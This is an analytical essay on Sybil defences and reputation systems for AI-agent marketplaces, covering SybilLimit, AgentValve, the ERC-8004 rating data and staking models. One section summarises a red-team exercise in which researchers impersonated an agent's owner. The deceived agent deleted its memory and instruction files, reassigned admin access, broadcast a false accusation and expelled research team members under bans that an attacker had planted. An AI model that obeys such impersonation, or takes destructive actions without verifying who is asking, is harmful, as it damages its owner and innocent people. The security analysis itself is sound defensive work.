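A network depends less on an evaluator's honesty if others can repeat the check. *ERC-8183* allows a program to act as evaluator, for example by verifying a mathematical proof. This works best when checking is much easier than doing the work. Finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given product can take enormous effort, but anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

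Other members can check a computation by running it again and comparing results. Alternatively, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a result is correct without revealing the private data behind it, and a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip, can certify which program ran. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) applies this kind of checking to trust decisions, so that parties who distrust one another can recompute them. It contrasts this with a central provider that enforces rules well within one organisation but that everyone has to trust.

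These methods work without anyone knowing the seller, but only when the task can be specified precisely and others can check the result. Hu and Rong add that proofs can take a lot of computation and that attackers can target the protected hardware. A proof that the agreed model produced a translation also doesn't show that the translation is accurate, and a program can pass every test and still contain a backdoor that the tests don't cover.

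### Votes weighted by a scarce resource

Members sometimes need to agree on something that none of them can check alone. If someone sends the same digital coin to two people, both payments carry valid signatures, and the members have to decide which came first. If each member had one vote, anyone who created enough identities could control the result. In *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto weighted votes by computing power instead.

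Computers on the network collect payments into blocks. To add a block, a computer has to find a number that, combined with the block's contents, produces a code beginning with enough zeros. It can find that number only by trial and error, but others can check it with a single calculation. Each block includes the code of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old payment has to redo that block and every later one. Members accept the chain that took the most work. A party with 10% of the computing power finds about 10% of the blocks, whether it uses one name or 1,000.

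Suppose an attacker has a share q of the computing power and honest members have p = 1 − q. If q is smaller than p, the probability that the attacker ever catches up from z blocks behind is

(q/p)^z.

An attacker with 10% of the power who is six blocks behind has about a 1 in 531,000 chance of catching up. A recipient who waits for six blocks after a payment faces a higher risk, about 1 in 4,100, because the attacker can secretly build a rival chain during the wait. Nakamoto calculated how many blocks a recipient must wait for to bring the risk below 0.1%. The last column assumes one block every ten minutes.

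| Attacker's share of computing power | Blocks to wait | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 57 hours |

An attacker with at least half the computing power will eventually catch up. The system therefore works without identities only if honest members control most of that power. Nakamoto argued that even an attacker with a majority would earn more by creating new coins honestly than by undermining the currency it held. This incentive would not deter an attacker who stood to gain more outside the network.

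Even a majority cannot create coins outside the rules or spend other people's, because every member can check payments and refuse invalid ones. It can only take back its own recent payments. Members vote on the order of payments, not on whether they are valid under the rules. A vote on whether a translation was accurate would lack this protection, so whoever owned the most computers could decide the answer.

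### Harms that no rule foresees

All of these mechanisms require somebody to define in advance what counts as a permitted act, acceptable work or a valid payment. Contracts rarely cover every case, which is one reason *Tempting the Agent* gives for relying on reputation. For example, a buyer can forbid a translator to share a contract they are translating, but cannot list every defensible choice of words that might favour the other side in a later lawsuit.

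Acts that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on harm from feedback and coordination among AI systems that each stay within their limits. For example, hundreds of purchasing agents that order early after news of a shortage may buy up the entire supply, even though none exceeds its budget.

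Chaffer and colleagues, who include Hu and Rong, therefore combine constraints with lasting, non-transferable identities and a system for deciding disputes. They want to prevent an operator from keeping an agent's money and abilities while discarding its liabilities. In the shortage, an adjudicator would want to know whether any buyer had caused a shortage before, and whether hundreds of buyers had acted separately or one party had run them all. Purchase records that list only the agents' names cannot show either.

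## Can a network detect false members without an outside authority?

A record of who trusts the buyers might show whether hundreds of them are one party, which purchase records cannot do. Douceur proved that strangers cannot find this out by testing one another, so the defences in this section start from members who already trust some of the others. One party can create as many accounts as it likes, but it still has to persuade honest people to trust them. A trust link from an honest member to a member the attacker controls is called an attack edge. If attack edges are rare, all the false members connect to the honest ones through a few links, and a network can limit what passes through those links without working out which members are false.

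### Random routes through a network of friends

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) turned this idea into a procedure that members can run among themselves, without any of them needing to see the whole network. It relies on friendships between people who trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack, such as colleagues or relatives.

Each member sends out a route that passes from friend to friend, for about 2,000 steps in a network of a million. Members forward routes by a fixed table, so all routes that arrive from one friend go to the same next friend. A member deciding whether to accept a newcomer checks whether their two routes meet. The routes of two honest members nearly always meet. If the steps reached members at random, two routes of 2,000 steps would have about four members in common on average, and would have none in common only about 2% of the time.

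A false member's route can reach an honest member's route only by crossing an attack edge. The fixed tables make all routes that cross the same attack edge merge into one path. They differ only in how many of their 2,000 steps remain, and the honest members along the path register one key for each remaining length. An attacker with one attack edge can therefore get about 2,000 false members accepted, even if it creates a million.

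Even so, 500 attack edges would be enough for the false members to outnumber the honest ones. Longer routes are also more likely to cross an attack edge. In a network with n honest members and g attack edges, a route of l steps from a random honest member has a probability of at most gl/n of crossing one. With a million honest members and 100 attack edges, that limit is 20% for a route of 2,000 steps and 0.2% for a route of 20 steps.

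In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues therefore replaced the single long route with many short ones. A member accepts a newcomer if one of its routes ends on the same friendship as one of the newcomer's. In experiments on an artificial network of a million members, this reduced the false members accepted per attack edge from about 2,000 to about 10.

| Attack edges | False members accepted by SybilGuard | False members accepted by SybilLimit |
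|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | No limit | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | No limit | 1,000,000 |

SybilLimit's guarantee also fails beyond roughly 100,000 attack edges. The paper proves that no method of this kind can reduce the number of false members accepted per attack edge below some constant, so further refinement cannot gain much.

Short routes work only if the network is fast mixing, meaning a route from any starting point could be almost anywhere after a few steps. Yu and Gibbons's team tested this on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough.

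*Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, a version for companies that can see the whole network. SybilRank first gives trust to a few accounts the company knows are real. In each round, every account passes its trust to its friends in equal shares. SybilRank stops after a few rounds and ranks the accounts with the least trust per friend as the most suspicious.

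Suppose 10,000 real accounts have 20 friends each, and 100 attack edges lead to 10,000 false accounts. In each round, roughly 100 of every 200,000 units of trust, or 0.05%, cross to the false accounts. After 14 rounds, those accounts hold about 0.7% of the trust. If the process never stopped, trust would settle in proportion to each account's number of friends, and the false accounts would look as trustworthy as the real ones.

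Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, lists both SybilRank and SybilGuard as tolerating a bounded number of false accounts per attack edge. At Tuenti, a Spanish social network, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. Only about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after user complaints were fake. At that rate, staff would have had to inspect 3.6 million accounts to find 180,000 fakes.

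But about 20,000 of the suspicious accounts did not deserve suspension, and the figure does not measure how many fakes ranked higher and escaped notice. SybilRank also needs an operator who sees every friendship and chooses the accounts to trust first. It makes an existing authority more efficient, whereas SybilGuard and SybilLimit are designed to work without one.

### Limits on what false members can take

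A network can also limit how much false members can take instead of removing them. Suppose each trust link has a capacity, the amount one member is willing to risk on another. Three attack edges, each with capacity 10, connect the honest members to an attacker with 1,000 false members. Any payment from an honest buyer to a false member must use capacity on at least one of those edges, so the false members can take at most 30 in total. Unlimited trust among the false members doesn't raise that limit. If the network instead let every well-rated seller receive 10, the same attacker could take 10,000.

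*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this principle to payments between AI agents. It builds on Bazaar, an earlier system for marketplaces that have an operator. In AgentValve, a program on a blockchain records the trust links and their capacities. To pay a seller, a buyer submits one or more chains of trust links that lead to the seller and have enough free capacity for the full price. The program then transfers the money directly to the seller and temporarily reserves the capacity used along each chain.

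The buyer's verdict decides what happens to the reserved capacity:

- After a good review, the program frees the capacity and adds the price of the job to the buyer's own trust in the seller.
- After a bad review, the capacity along the whole chain is gone for good.
- If the buyer gives a neutral review, or none before the deadline, the program frees the capacity and adds nothing.

New sellers have no incoming trust, but they can buy some from TrustRoots, a group of members that the protocol assumes to be honest, for a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity they receive. An attacker who wants 10 units of initial capacity for each of 1,000 sellers must pay 10,000. AgentValve needs no operator once it is running, but somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, and the guarantee depends on that choice.

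To test the limit, Zhang and his co-authors built a trust network of 1,055 members from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026. They treated parts of it as hostile and added up to 10,000 false members. The amount at risk stayed at the capacity of the attack edges. Under two comparison rules, which counted good reviews or the value of past sales, it rose in proportion to the number of false members, reaching 10,000 times as much. This confirms that the software stays within a limit the paper had already proved, but it does not show how many attack edges a real attacker would obtain, because the experiment fixed them in advance.

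This protection also causes some honest buyers' payments to be refused. In a sample of 100 payments on the Ethereum network, AgentValve admitted 50 when it allowed chains of up to ten links and up to eight chains per payment. The trust links did not have enough capacity to carry another 44 by any route, and the limits on chains excluded the remaining 6. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 members, the same settings admitted every payment. The protocol may therefore work well in a mature market and badly in a new one. Admitting a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21 and used about three times as much computation as an ordinary token transfer.

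Longer chains let more payments through but also let hostile buyers do more damage. A buyer can leave a bad review after good work and destroy capacity between honest members along the chain. AgentValve limits this damage to a multiple of what the attacker has paid honest sellers, and the multiple is one less than the maximum number of links. With chains of up to ten links, each unit paid can destroy up to nine units of capacity. In the Ethereum data, with chains of up to eight links, the average was 3.6 rather than the maximum of seven because some links had too little capacity to lose more.

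### False members with real friends

All these methods need attack edges to be rare and honest members to be well connected to one another. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) examined what four of them, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, actually detect. They built an artificial network of two communities with 256 members each and only a few links between them. Then they picked a trusted member in one community and compared how the four methods ranked everyone else.

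The rankings agreed most closely when the researchers cut each list after 256 places. Every method ranked the trusted member's own community first and the other community second, but the orders within each community had little in common. The methods were detecting who belonged to the trusted member's community, so they treat an honest member of a distant community much like a false one.

In an agent market, sellers who translate only between two rare languages might deal mostly with one another. A buyer elsewhere could reject all of them, although each is a separate and honest business. Loosening the limit to accept them would also let in more false members. Viswanath's team concluded that networks with clear communities are inherently more vulnerable, and that attackers in them can do a great deal with a few links. The measurements in *SybilLimit* are more encouraging, but they cover only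 three networks, and a new market for agents may be quite different.

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied fake accounts identified by Renren, a large Chinese social network. Most had no links to other fakes and had befriended ordinary users instead, contrary to the idea that false members cluster behind a few links.

Limits on the number of false members per attack edge don't keep any out if every false member has its own real friends. Suppose an attacker runs 1,000 false members and each persuades five honest people to trust it. The attacker then has 5,000 attack edges. At 10 false members per edge, SybilLimit would allow 50,000, so all 1,000 get in without violating the theorem.

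Renren friendships were much weaker than the trust SybilGuard assumes. Yu and Kaminsky's team had warned that by "friends" they meant something quite different from contacts in an online chat room, so Renren does not refute their theorem. But agents have no relatives or old colleagues. A network of agents would have to use their principals' friendships, which strangers in a global market mostly lack, or build trust links from past dealings, as AgentValve does. *SybilLimit* classes links built from past dealings as considerably weaker.

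Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the periphery of a network also defeat methods based on finding poorly connected groups. This is probably because honest members at the periphery also have few links. A small group of real newcomers who know one existing member has the same pattern of links as a small group of false ones.

One response is to give less weight to friendships with users who are likely to accept attackers as friends. *Íntegro* (2017) tries to predict who those users are, since attackers can befriend many real users. Boshmaf (2016) reports that this made detection at Tuenti up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so in at least part of that comparison SybilRank was right about at most roughly 10% of the accounts it flagged, far below the 90% in the earlier test. The two tests may have covered different parts of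 the ranking, but the gap suggests that a good result in one trial may not last.

### What an attacker gains by earning trust

A patient attacker can raise these limits by winning the real trust of more honest people. If it wins over ten a month for two years, it has 240 attack edges, enough for about 2,400 false members under SybilLimit. Software that can keep up many friendly conversations at once may reduce the effort needed to gain each edge.

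AgentValve makes this process easy to calculate. Suppose a seller in the translation market charges 5 units per job and does 1,000 jobs well. Each satisfied buyer's trust in the seller grows by 5, so the seller ends up with 5,000 units of incoming capacity. It can then accept up to 5,000 units in payments and deliver nothing. The limit still holds, but it has risen from the amount of the seller's small initial purchase to 5,000 units.

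This still improves on a reputation score. The seller can steal only about as much as it earned through honest sales, and the first buyers to complain use up the capacity. With an ordinary score, the same 1,000 good reviews might persuade a buyer to risk any amount. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits the risk at one moment, not the total lost over time. If buyers do not notice a fraud before the deadline, the program frees the capacity and the seller can use it again.

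Like escrow, the limit covers only the price of the job, not the 100,000 units a buyer could lose through an altered bank account number. The buyer would probably leave a good review for the translation, which would raise the seller's limit.

### Judging members by their conduct

Networks can also look at how members behave. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a system tested at Facebook that examines whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond, since people respond differently to fake and real users. It performed well on accounts that had sent only a few requests, with an AUC above 0.9. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real account, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. SybilEdge learned from accounts already labelled as real or fake, and an open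 network has nobody to supply such labels.

Human judges might notice things that software misses. *Social Turing Tests* reports that attackers were creating fakes realistic enough to befriend real users and evade most automated detection. It therefore tested how well experts and paid online workers could spot them. The profiles came from Facebook and Renren, and accuracy on them is a poor guide to how well people would recognise accounts written by current language models.

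In a network of AI agents, recognising machine-written text would not help, because the honest members are machines too. The network needs to identify which agents act for the same party. Similar wording is weak evidence of this, since thousands of unrelated parties may use the same model. Timing may not be conclusive either, as Li found with the four Moltbook accounts. Payments can help. On a blockchain, for instance, anyone can see whether several reviewers received their first money from the same account. But if an agency sets up and funds agents for many small businesses, those businesses would look like one party.

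Even a fairly accurate detector can harm many honest members if false ones are uncommon. Suppose a network has 100,000 members, and a detector catches 90% of the false ones but also flags 5% of the honest ones.

| Share of members that are false | False members flagged | Honest members flagged | Share of flagged members that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
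| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

If 1% of members are false and the network expels everyone the detector flags, it expels more than five honest members for every false one. For honest members to make up only a tenth of those expelled, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest member in 1,000. The original detector would be quite useful in a network where half the members are false, so an error rate means little unless we also know the share of false members.

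Tuenti could have staff inspect suspicious accounts before suspending them. Without an authority, members would have to decide for themselves whom to avoid. If they used different evidence, a wrongly suspected seller would lose only some customers, but if they all ran the same popular detector, an honest seller it flagged would lose every customer and have nobody to appeal to.

### Agents that misjudged who was addressing them

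Agents also have to recognise parties they already know. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, February 2026) describes a two-week exercise that included several tests of this. The six agents ran on the models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and talked to people and each other on Discord, a chat service.

In one test, a researcher posed as an agent's owner by using the owner's display name. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher, it noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it relied on the display name and tone and obeyed. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the researcher rename it and reassign administrative access.

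The same weakness can turn social enforcement against innocent people. After the two weeks, a researcher again posed as the owner and told the agent that a named person was planning to harm the owner and others. The agent sent the accusation to its entire mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook, but the agent happened to be suspended there. A false accusation can spread as fast as the true ones on Sugaya and Wolitzky's blacklists.

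Another researcher persuaded the agent to adopt a shared set of rules in a document that the researcher could keep editing. The researcher later added a list of banned members with reasons for each ban. When asked to enforce the bans, the agent removed people from the server, including members of the research team, without checking who had written the rules.

Two other agents resisted an impostor, though partly by luck. They received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking the account that had supposedly been stolen, and a thief would have given the same reassuring answer. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as confirmation, but that agreement added little evidence because both relied on the same account.

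In an encouraging case from the same exercise, a researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When they exchanged summaries of their work, the agent that had refused warned the other that the researcher was making the same requests of both, and the other agreed to refuse in future. Nobody had told them to compare notes, so this was a small example of the gossip on which the hopeful view depends. However, the researchers could not find the new policy in the second agent's memory files, so it may have been lost when the conversation ended.

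These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Shapira's team was looking for weaknesses, and several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agents also had unusually broad permissions and took messages from strangers, which OpenClaw's security guidance advises against. Writing the owner's permanent ID into an agent's instructions would have prevented some of the failures, but only on Discord. An owner who uses several services could instead sign instructions with a long-term key.

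### A measurement that could settle the question

The published tests don't measure the most important quantity, which is how quickly an attacker's trust links grow in number as it adds members and as time passes. Researchers could measure this in a working agent market where an auditor knows which principal runs each agent but doesn't tell the members. Paid teams with equal budgets would spend a year trying to win trust, each using 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 agents. The auditor would record every trust link from an honest member to one of the teams' agents.

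If a team with 1,000 agents ended up with about as many links as a team with one, the number of attack edges would depend on a team's money and effort, not on how many agents it ran. SybilLimit and AgentValve would then work as intended. If links grew in proportion to the number of agents, as the Renren study suggests they might, these methods would fail in practice even though their proofs are correct. The growth in links over the year would show how much an attacker gains by waiting.

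The same trial could measure how often each method rejects honest members. It should report rejections of newcomers and members of small communities separately, since an overall average would hide how often these groups are rejected. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags no more than one honest principal in 1,000, researchers would have to test about 3,000 independent honest principals without a single false alarm.

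## What does it cost to fake or replace a good reputation?

A trial like that would also show what each team spent on its reputation. Part of the answer is already public for one working system, because blockchains record the fee for every rating. ERC-8004, the standard for registering and rating AI agents, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and five co-authors, covers every registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May. The total was 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

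### Ratings for a quarter of a cent

Any account can rate any agent except one that it owns or operates. The rater doesn't need to have bought anything and pays only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee per rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Owners who want to rate their own agents can send a little money to a new account and rate from there.

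Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the highest possible rating is 100. To raise the average to a target τ, an attacker has to add

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

top ratings, rounded up. For an agent with 20 ratings that average 80 and a target of 90, k is 20 × 10 / 10, or 20. Twenty ratings cost about five cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum. An agent with 1,000 ratings at the same average would need 1,000 more, which cost $2.70 on Base. Most agents had far fewer ratings than that. Among those rated on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed one top rating to reach an average of 90, and between 68% and 88% needed five or fewer, depending on the chain.

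The registry as deployed is even easier to manipulate, because it doesn't limit ratings to 100. It accepts positive and negative numbers of up to 39 digits. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A competitor could have brought that average to zero for the price of a single rating of about −155,000.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the range of ratings and replacing the average with a median or a similar measure. This would stop the single extreme rating but do little against many ordinary ones. If all 20 of the agent's ratings are exactly 80, an attacker who adds 21 ratings of 100 raises the median to 100 for less than six cents.

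ERC-8004 warns that unfiltered average ratings are open to Sybil attacks, so it requires callers to choose whose ratings to count. It also relies on other developers to build systems that score the reviewers, but none had appeared by the time of the study. The five-cent figure is therefore the cost of fooling someone who takes the registry's plain average at face value.

The sums at risk were small too. On Base, agents with payments that the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a rating, so forging one costs little relative to the business it might attract. But the study did not investigate whether anyone had lost money because of a false score.

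### Who wrote the ratings

Xiong and colleagues estimated how many raters were independent by tracing their funding, since a new blockchain account needs money for fees before it can do anything. They identified who first funded each rater, then who first funded that sender, until they reached a common source. They flagged raters who shared a source, even if it had funded them on different chains. Then they removed the flagged accounts' ratings and checked what was left.

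| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of those accounts flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged accounts | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder suggests that one party controls the accounts, but doesn't prove it. An agency may fund agents for many small businesses, and a cryptocurrency exchange may send the first money to thousands of unrelated customers. The only funders Xiong and colleagues report excluding are smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain. Exchanges often pay customers from ordinary accounts, so this exclusion wouldn't remove them. The flagged shares therefore probably overstate how many raters were fake.

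The behaviour of some groups of accounts is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them made no further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70.

Someone trying to promote an agent would be unlikely to give it a score of 70. Where an agent also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings went disproportionately to agents that offered a working service, which fits paid promotion. On Base, they covered nearly every kind of agent, which looks more like software filling the registry with activity. In either case, buyers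 can't learn from these ratings how an agent treats customers.

### Asking for proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues also recommend that each rating refer to a real payment or task. A rating can already cite a payment, but the registry does not check the citation, and only 0.6% of ratings on Base cited one. The researchers flagged 92.6% of these, the same share as among ratings with no evidence, and concluded that a claimed payment is almost no help in judging whether a rating is genuine.

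Their own data complicate this conclusion. Of the 770 ratings on Base that cited a payment, 669 included an identifier that matched a real transfer, and all but one of those transfers went into the same escrow system. The flagged raters may have been paying agents they controlled, or the funding test may have grouped together real customers of one platform. The published figures fit both explanations.

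A strict payment rule would still allow the first kind of fraud, because a fake rating costs the attacker only the money they can't get back. Suppose the registry counted only ratings backed by a payment and gave larger payments more weight. A seller could pay itself 100 units from a second account, post a good rating, return the money and start again. After 20 rounds, it would appear to have made 2,000 units of sales to satisfied customers. If the escrow service took 1% of each payment, the seller would have spent 20 units.

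Another recommendation is to cap the combined influence of raters who share a funder. If the cap applied to exchanges, thousands of honest raters who use the same exchange would share a single vote. Exempting exchanges would let an attacker evade the cap by withdrawing money from one exchange account to 1,000 new addresses.

### When a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting

Some attackers build a reputation by doing good work, so the relevant cost is what they give up when they cheat. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model this choice. Buyers give an agent more or less business depending on its score and the length of the record behind that score. In each round, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money entrusted to it and starts again from a worse position. A better reputation increases both the fees an honest agent can expect and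 the amount a dishonest one can take.

Let v be the volume of business in a round, θ the share of it that the agent can steal, and f its fee as a share of volume. The agent may have to deposit a stake equal to a share κ of the volume. While the money is on deposit, the agent gives up a return of a on each unit. Coming back after cheating costs K. In one round, cheating pays (θ − κ)v − K and honest work pays (f − aκ)v, leaving aside the cost of doing the work. Cheating brings no immediate gain if

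κ ≥ (θ − f − K/v) / (1 − a).

Suppose a seller can steal half the volume, charges a 5% fee, gives up 2% on its stake and pays 10 to re-enter. With a volume of 100, the required stake is 0.35/0.98, or about 36% of volume. A cheat would take 50, lose the stake of 35.7 and pay 10 to return, which leaves 4.3. An honest seller would earn a fee of 5 and give up 0.7 on the stake, which also leaves 4.3.

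| Volume | Gain from cheating over honest work, without a stake | Stake that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | None |
| 100 | 35 | 36% of volume |
| 1,000 | 440 | 45% of volume |
| 10,000 | 4,490 | 46% of volume |

The re-entry cost of 10 is enough to deter the smallest seller but has almost no effect on the largest, for whom nearly all the deterrence has to come from the stake.

This comparison covers a single round, so it leaves out the honest income that a cheat gives up later and whatever the cheat can still earn after starting again. Gatta and colleagues add both, and find a simple rule for the case in which reputations change very slowly. Without a stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

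θ > f / (1 − δ),

where δ is again the discount factor. The right-hand side is the total of all future fees on each unit of volume. With the numbers above, the two sides are equal at δ = 0.9, when the agent cares about roughly ten rounds.

A more patient seller, with δ = 0.95 and a volume of 100, values its future fees at 100. If it cheats, it gets 40 after the re-entry cost, plus very little from a new name whose reputation will take a long time to build. It therefore stays honest without any stake, although the one-round formula required a stake of 36%. A less patient seller, with δ = 0.85, values the same fees at about 33, so it would cheat for the 40. At a volume of 40, the less patient seller would stay honest, because honesty is worth about 13 to it and cheating 10. It switches to cheating once its volume passes 60, so buyers who give it more business because of its good record can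 create the temptation to cheat.

At the other extreme, a cheat may be able to rebuild its reputation immediately. Its future is then the same whether it cheats or not, so the one-round formula gives the full answer. A registry where 20 top ratings cost five cents may be close to this case for anyone who trusts its averages. If the re-entry cost is also nearly zero, the example seller needs a stake of about 46% at any volume.

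Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically for cases in between and measured the share of possible reputations at which an agent would cheat. The share generally fell as stakes rose and as agents became more patient. It was also smaller when a cheat had to start again under a new name than when it could continue under the old one with a lower score. A cheat can therefore do better by keeping its old name than by whitewashing if the scoring rule leaves it most of its reputation after a theft.

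### What stakes cost honest members

A stake also costs honest agents money, because they can't use what they have deposited. In the example with a volume of 100, the deposit costs the seller 0.7 units of its 5-unit fee, or 14%. The seller also needs about 36 units before it can start, which is about seven rounds of fees. Friedman and Resnick object that entry fees exclude honest people who are poor. The same objection applies to stakes, although the owner eventually gets the stake back.

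Gatta and colleagues also found that a larger deposit can narrow the advantage of honesty for an agent with a lot of business, if the deposit could earn more elsewhere in each round than the agent's own discount rate, 1 − δ. In the slow-moving case, this never leads an honest agent to cheat as long as the cost of the deposit stays below the fee. They leave open what happens when the deposit is so large that its cost reaches or exceeds the fee.

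Higher stakes also lead honest agents to put less effort into their work. Good work brings more business, but each additional unit of business requires a larger deposit and is worth less to the agent. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They also suggest paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses.

Their model assumes that a cheat always loses its stake, but in practice somebody has to prove the theft. Suppose the seller in the example abandons its name after cheating, whether or not the theft is proved, and victims can prove only half of such thefts. The stake must then rise from 36% of volume to 73%. If they can prove only 30%, it must be 125%, so the seller would have to deposit more than buyers entrust to it. When work is hard to check, such as a translation with a subtle error, the stake needed to deter cheating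 may be far more than the seller can afford.

The model also assumes that an agent can steal no more than the volume it handles, so it doesn't cover a translator who diverts 100,000 by changing an account number.

### The price of a verified account

Networks can also raise the cost of a name by requiring something harder to get than a key, such as a phone number. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses prices that Thomas and colleagues published for Google accounts. Sellers of verification codes charged $140 per thousand, or 14 cents per account. SIM cards cost 14 to 42 cents each, but one phone number could verify several accounts. In fact, 58% of abusive accounts were in groups of five or more that shared a number. If each card verifies five accounts, the cost falls to 3 to 8 cents per account. The paper uses these figures to test its method and does not present them as current prices.

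An estimate that assumes one card per account can therefore be five times too high. A service can reduce the saving from reusing a card by limiting how many accounts each number can verify. With a limit of three, the 42-cent card would cost 14 cents per account, the same as buying codes.

Stricter checks cost far more to defeat. *SoK* (2023) analyses how services could verify that users are human, unique and where they claim to be. It estimates that a fake identity document costs $200 and a fake credit card $25 to $300. If the service also checks addresses, the modelled attacker rents space for $1,500 a month and hires people for $4,000 a month each. This attack would cost about $17 million a month in total. These figures rest on a model's assumptions, and nobody has tested whether a real attacker would find a cheaper way.

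Identity checks have one advantage over entry fees. Most honest people already have a phone and perhaps a passport, so a check costs them little, while an attacker has to pay again for every additional name. But the attacker's total cost depends on how many names it uses, not how much it can steal with them. A $200 document would discourage someone who hopes to make $50 from a name, but not someone who expects $5,000.

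### Names prepared in advance

In the earlier example of a 12-period probation, a cheat with a spare name ready avoided the usual loss of about 87 units and paid only to maintain the spare. If hosting and occasional activity cost 0.10 units per period, maintaining a name through its probation costs 1.20 units.

An attacker who wants to use up one name every period needs 12 names in probation at any time, but still pays only 1.20 for each. Extending probation to 60 periods would raise the price of a prepared name to 6, but an honest newcomer would then lose 95% of its future earnings.

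The ERC-8004 registries contain many idle names. By May 2026, 53% of the agents on Ethereum and 37% of those on Base had never had a registration file, which is where an agent describes its services. On Base, 11,800 rated agents, or 41% of the total, had no file at the end of the study. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire an old name along with its ratings. Xiong and colleagues regard most of these names as placeholders, and nothing in the data shows that anyone is saving them for fraud. Platforms also register names in bulk for other people. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

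A network can require newcomers to do useful work instead of just waiting. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes such rules for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. Newcomers cannot review other agents' contributions until they have completed a set number of interactions and have a good enough score. After that, their votes are weighted by reputation, up to a maximum for each identity, so that no single identity can dominate a decision.

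This bound limits what an attacker can do with one name but not with many, which gives the attacker a reason to build up many respectable names instead of one outstanding one. Suppose a name needs 20 accepted contributions before it can vote, and software can produce an acceptable contribution for one cent. A voting name then costs 20 cents, and 1,000 of them cost $200. Johnson points out that agents can pass through the early stages much faster than people because taking part costs them so little. This speed helps attackers as much as honest agents.

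A bloc of prepared names could also raise its own reputation. Under Johnson's rules, an agent gains reputation when its vote agrees with the final decision. If the attacker's names have enough combined weight to decide the outcome, each gains reputation, and honest members who disagreed lose it. In simulations with 100 agents, Johnson's protocol chose good contributions more reliably than a simple majority vote, with a precision of 0.807 against 0.740 under the harsher of two conditions. But Johnson left a full analysis of adaptive attackers to later work.

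Johnson also makes old evidence fade, so that a name has to stay active to keep its influence. As specified, the rule may not achieve this, because an agent's score is its good outcomes divided by all its outcomes, and both counts shrink at the same rate while the agent is idle. For example, a name with 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones has a score of 0.9. After 100 idle rounds at the rate used in the simulations, it has about 33 good and 4 bad, and the score is still 0.9. Since voting weight depends on the score and not on the amount of evidence, the idle name keeps its voting weight. To make spare names harder to maintain, the rule would have to move idle names back towards a newcomer's weight, but then honest members who had been away would lose standing too.

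### Costs that grow with the prize

These requirements differ in how much they take from a large thief, a small thief and an honest newcomer. The table assumes that a cheat steals half of its volume, that re-entry is otherwise almost free, and that victims can prove the theft.

| Requirement | Cost to a cheat who steals 50 | Cost to a cheat who steals 5,000 | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
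| Entry fee of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Probation of 12 periods, with a spare name ready | 1.20 | 1.20 | 46% of future earnings |
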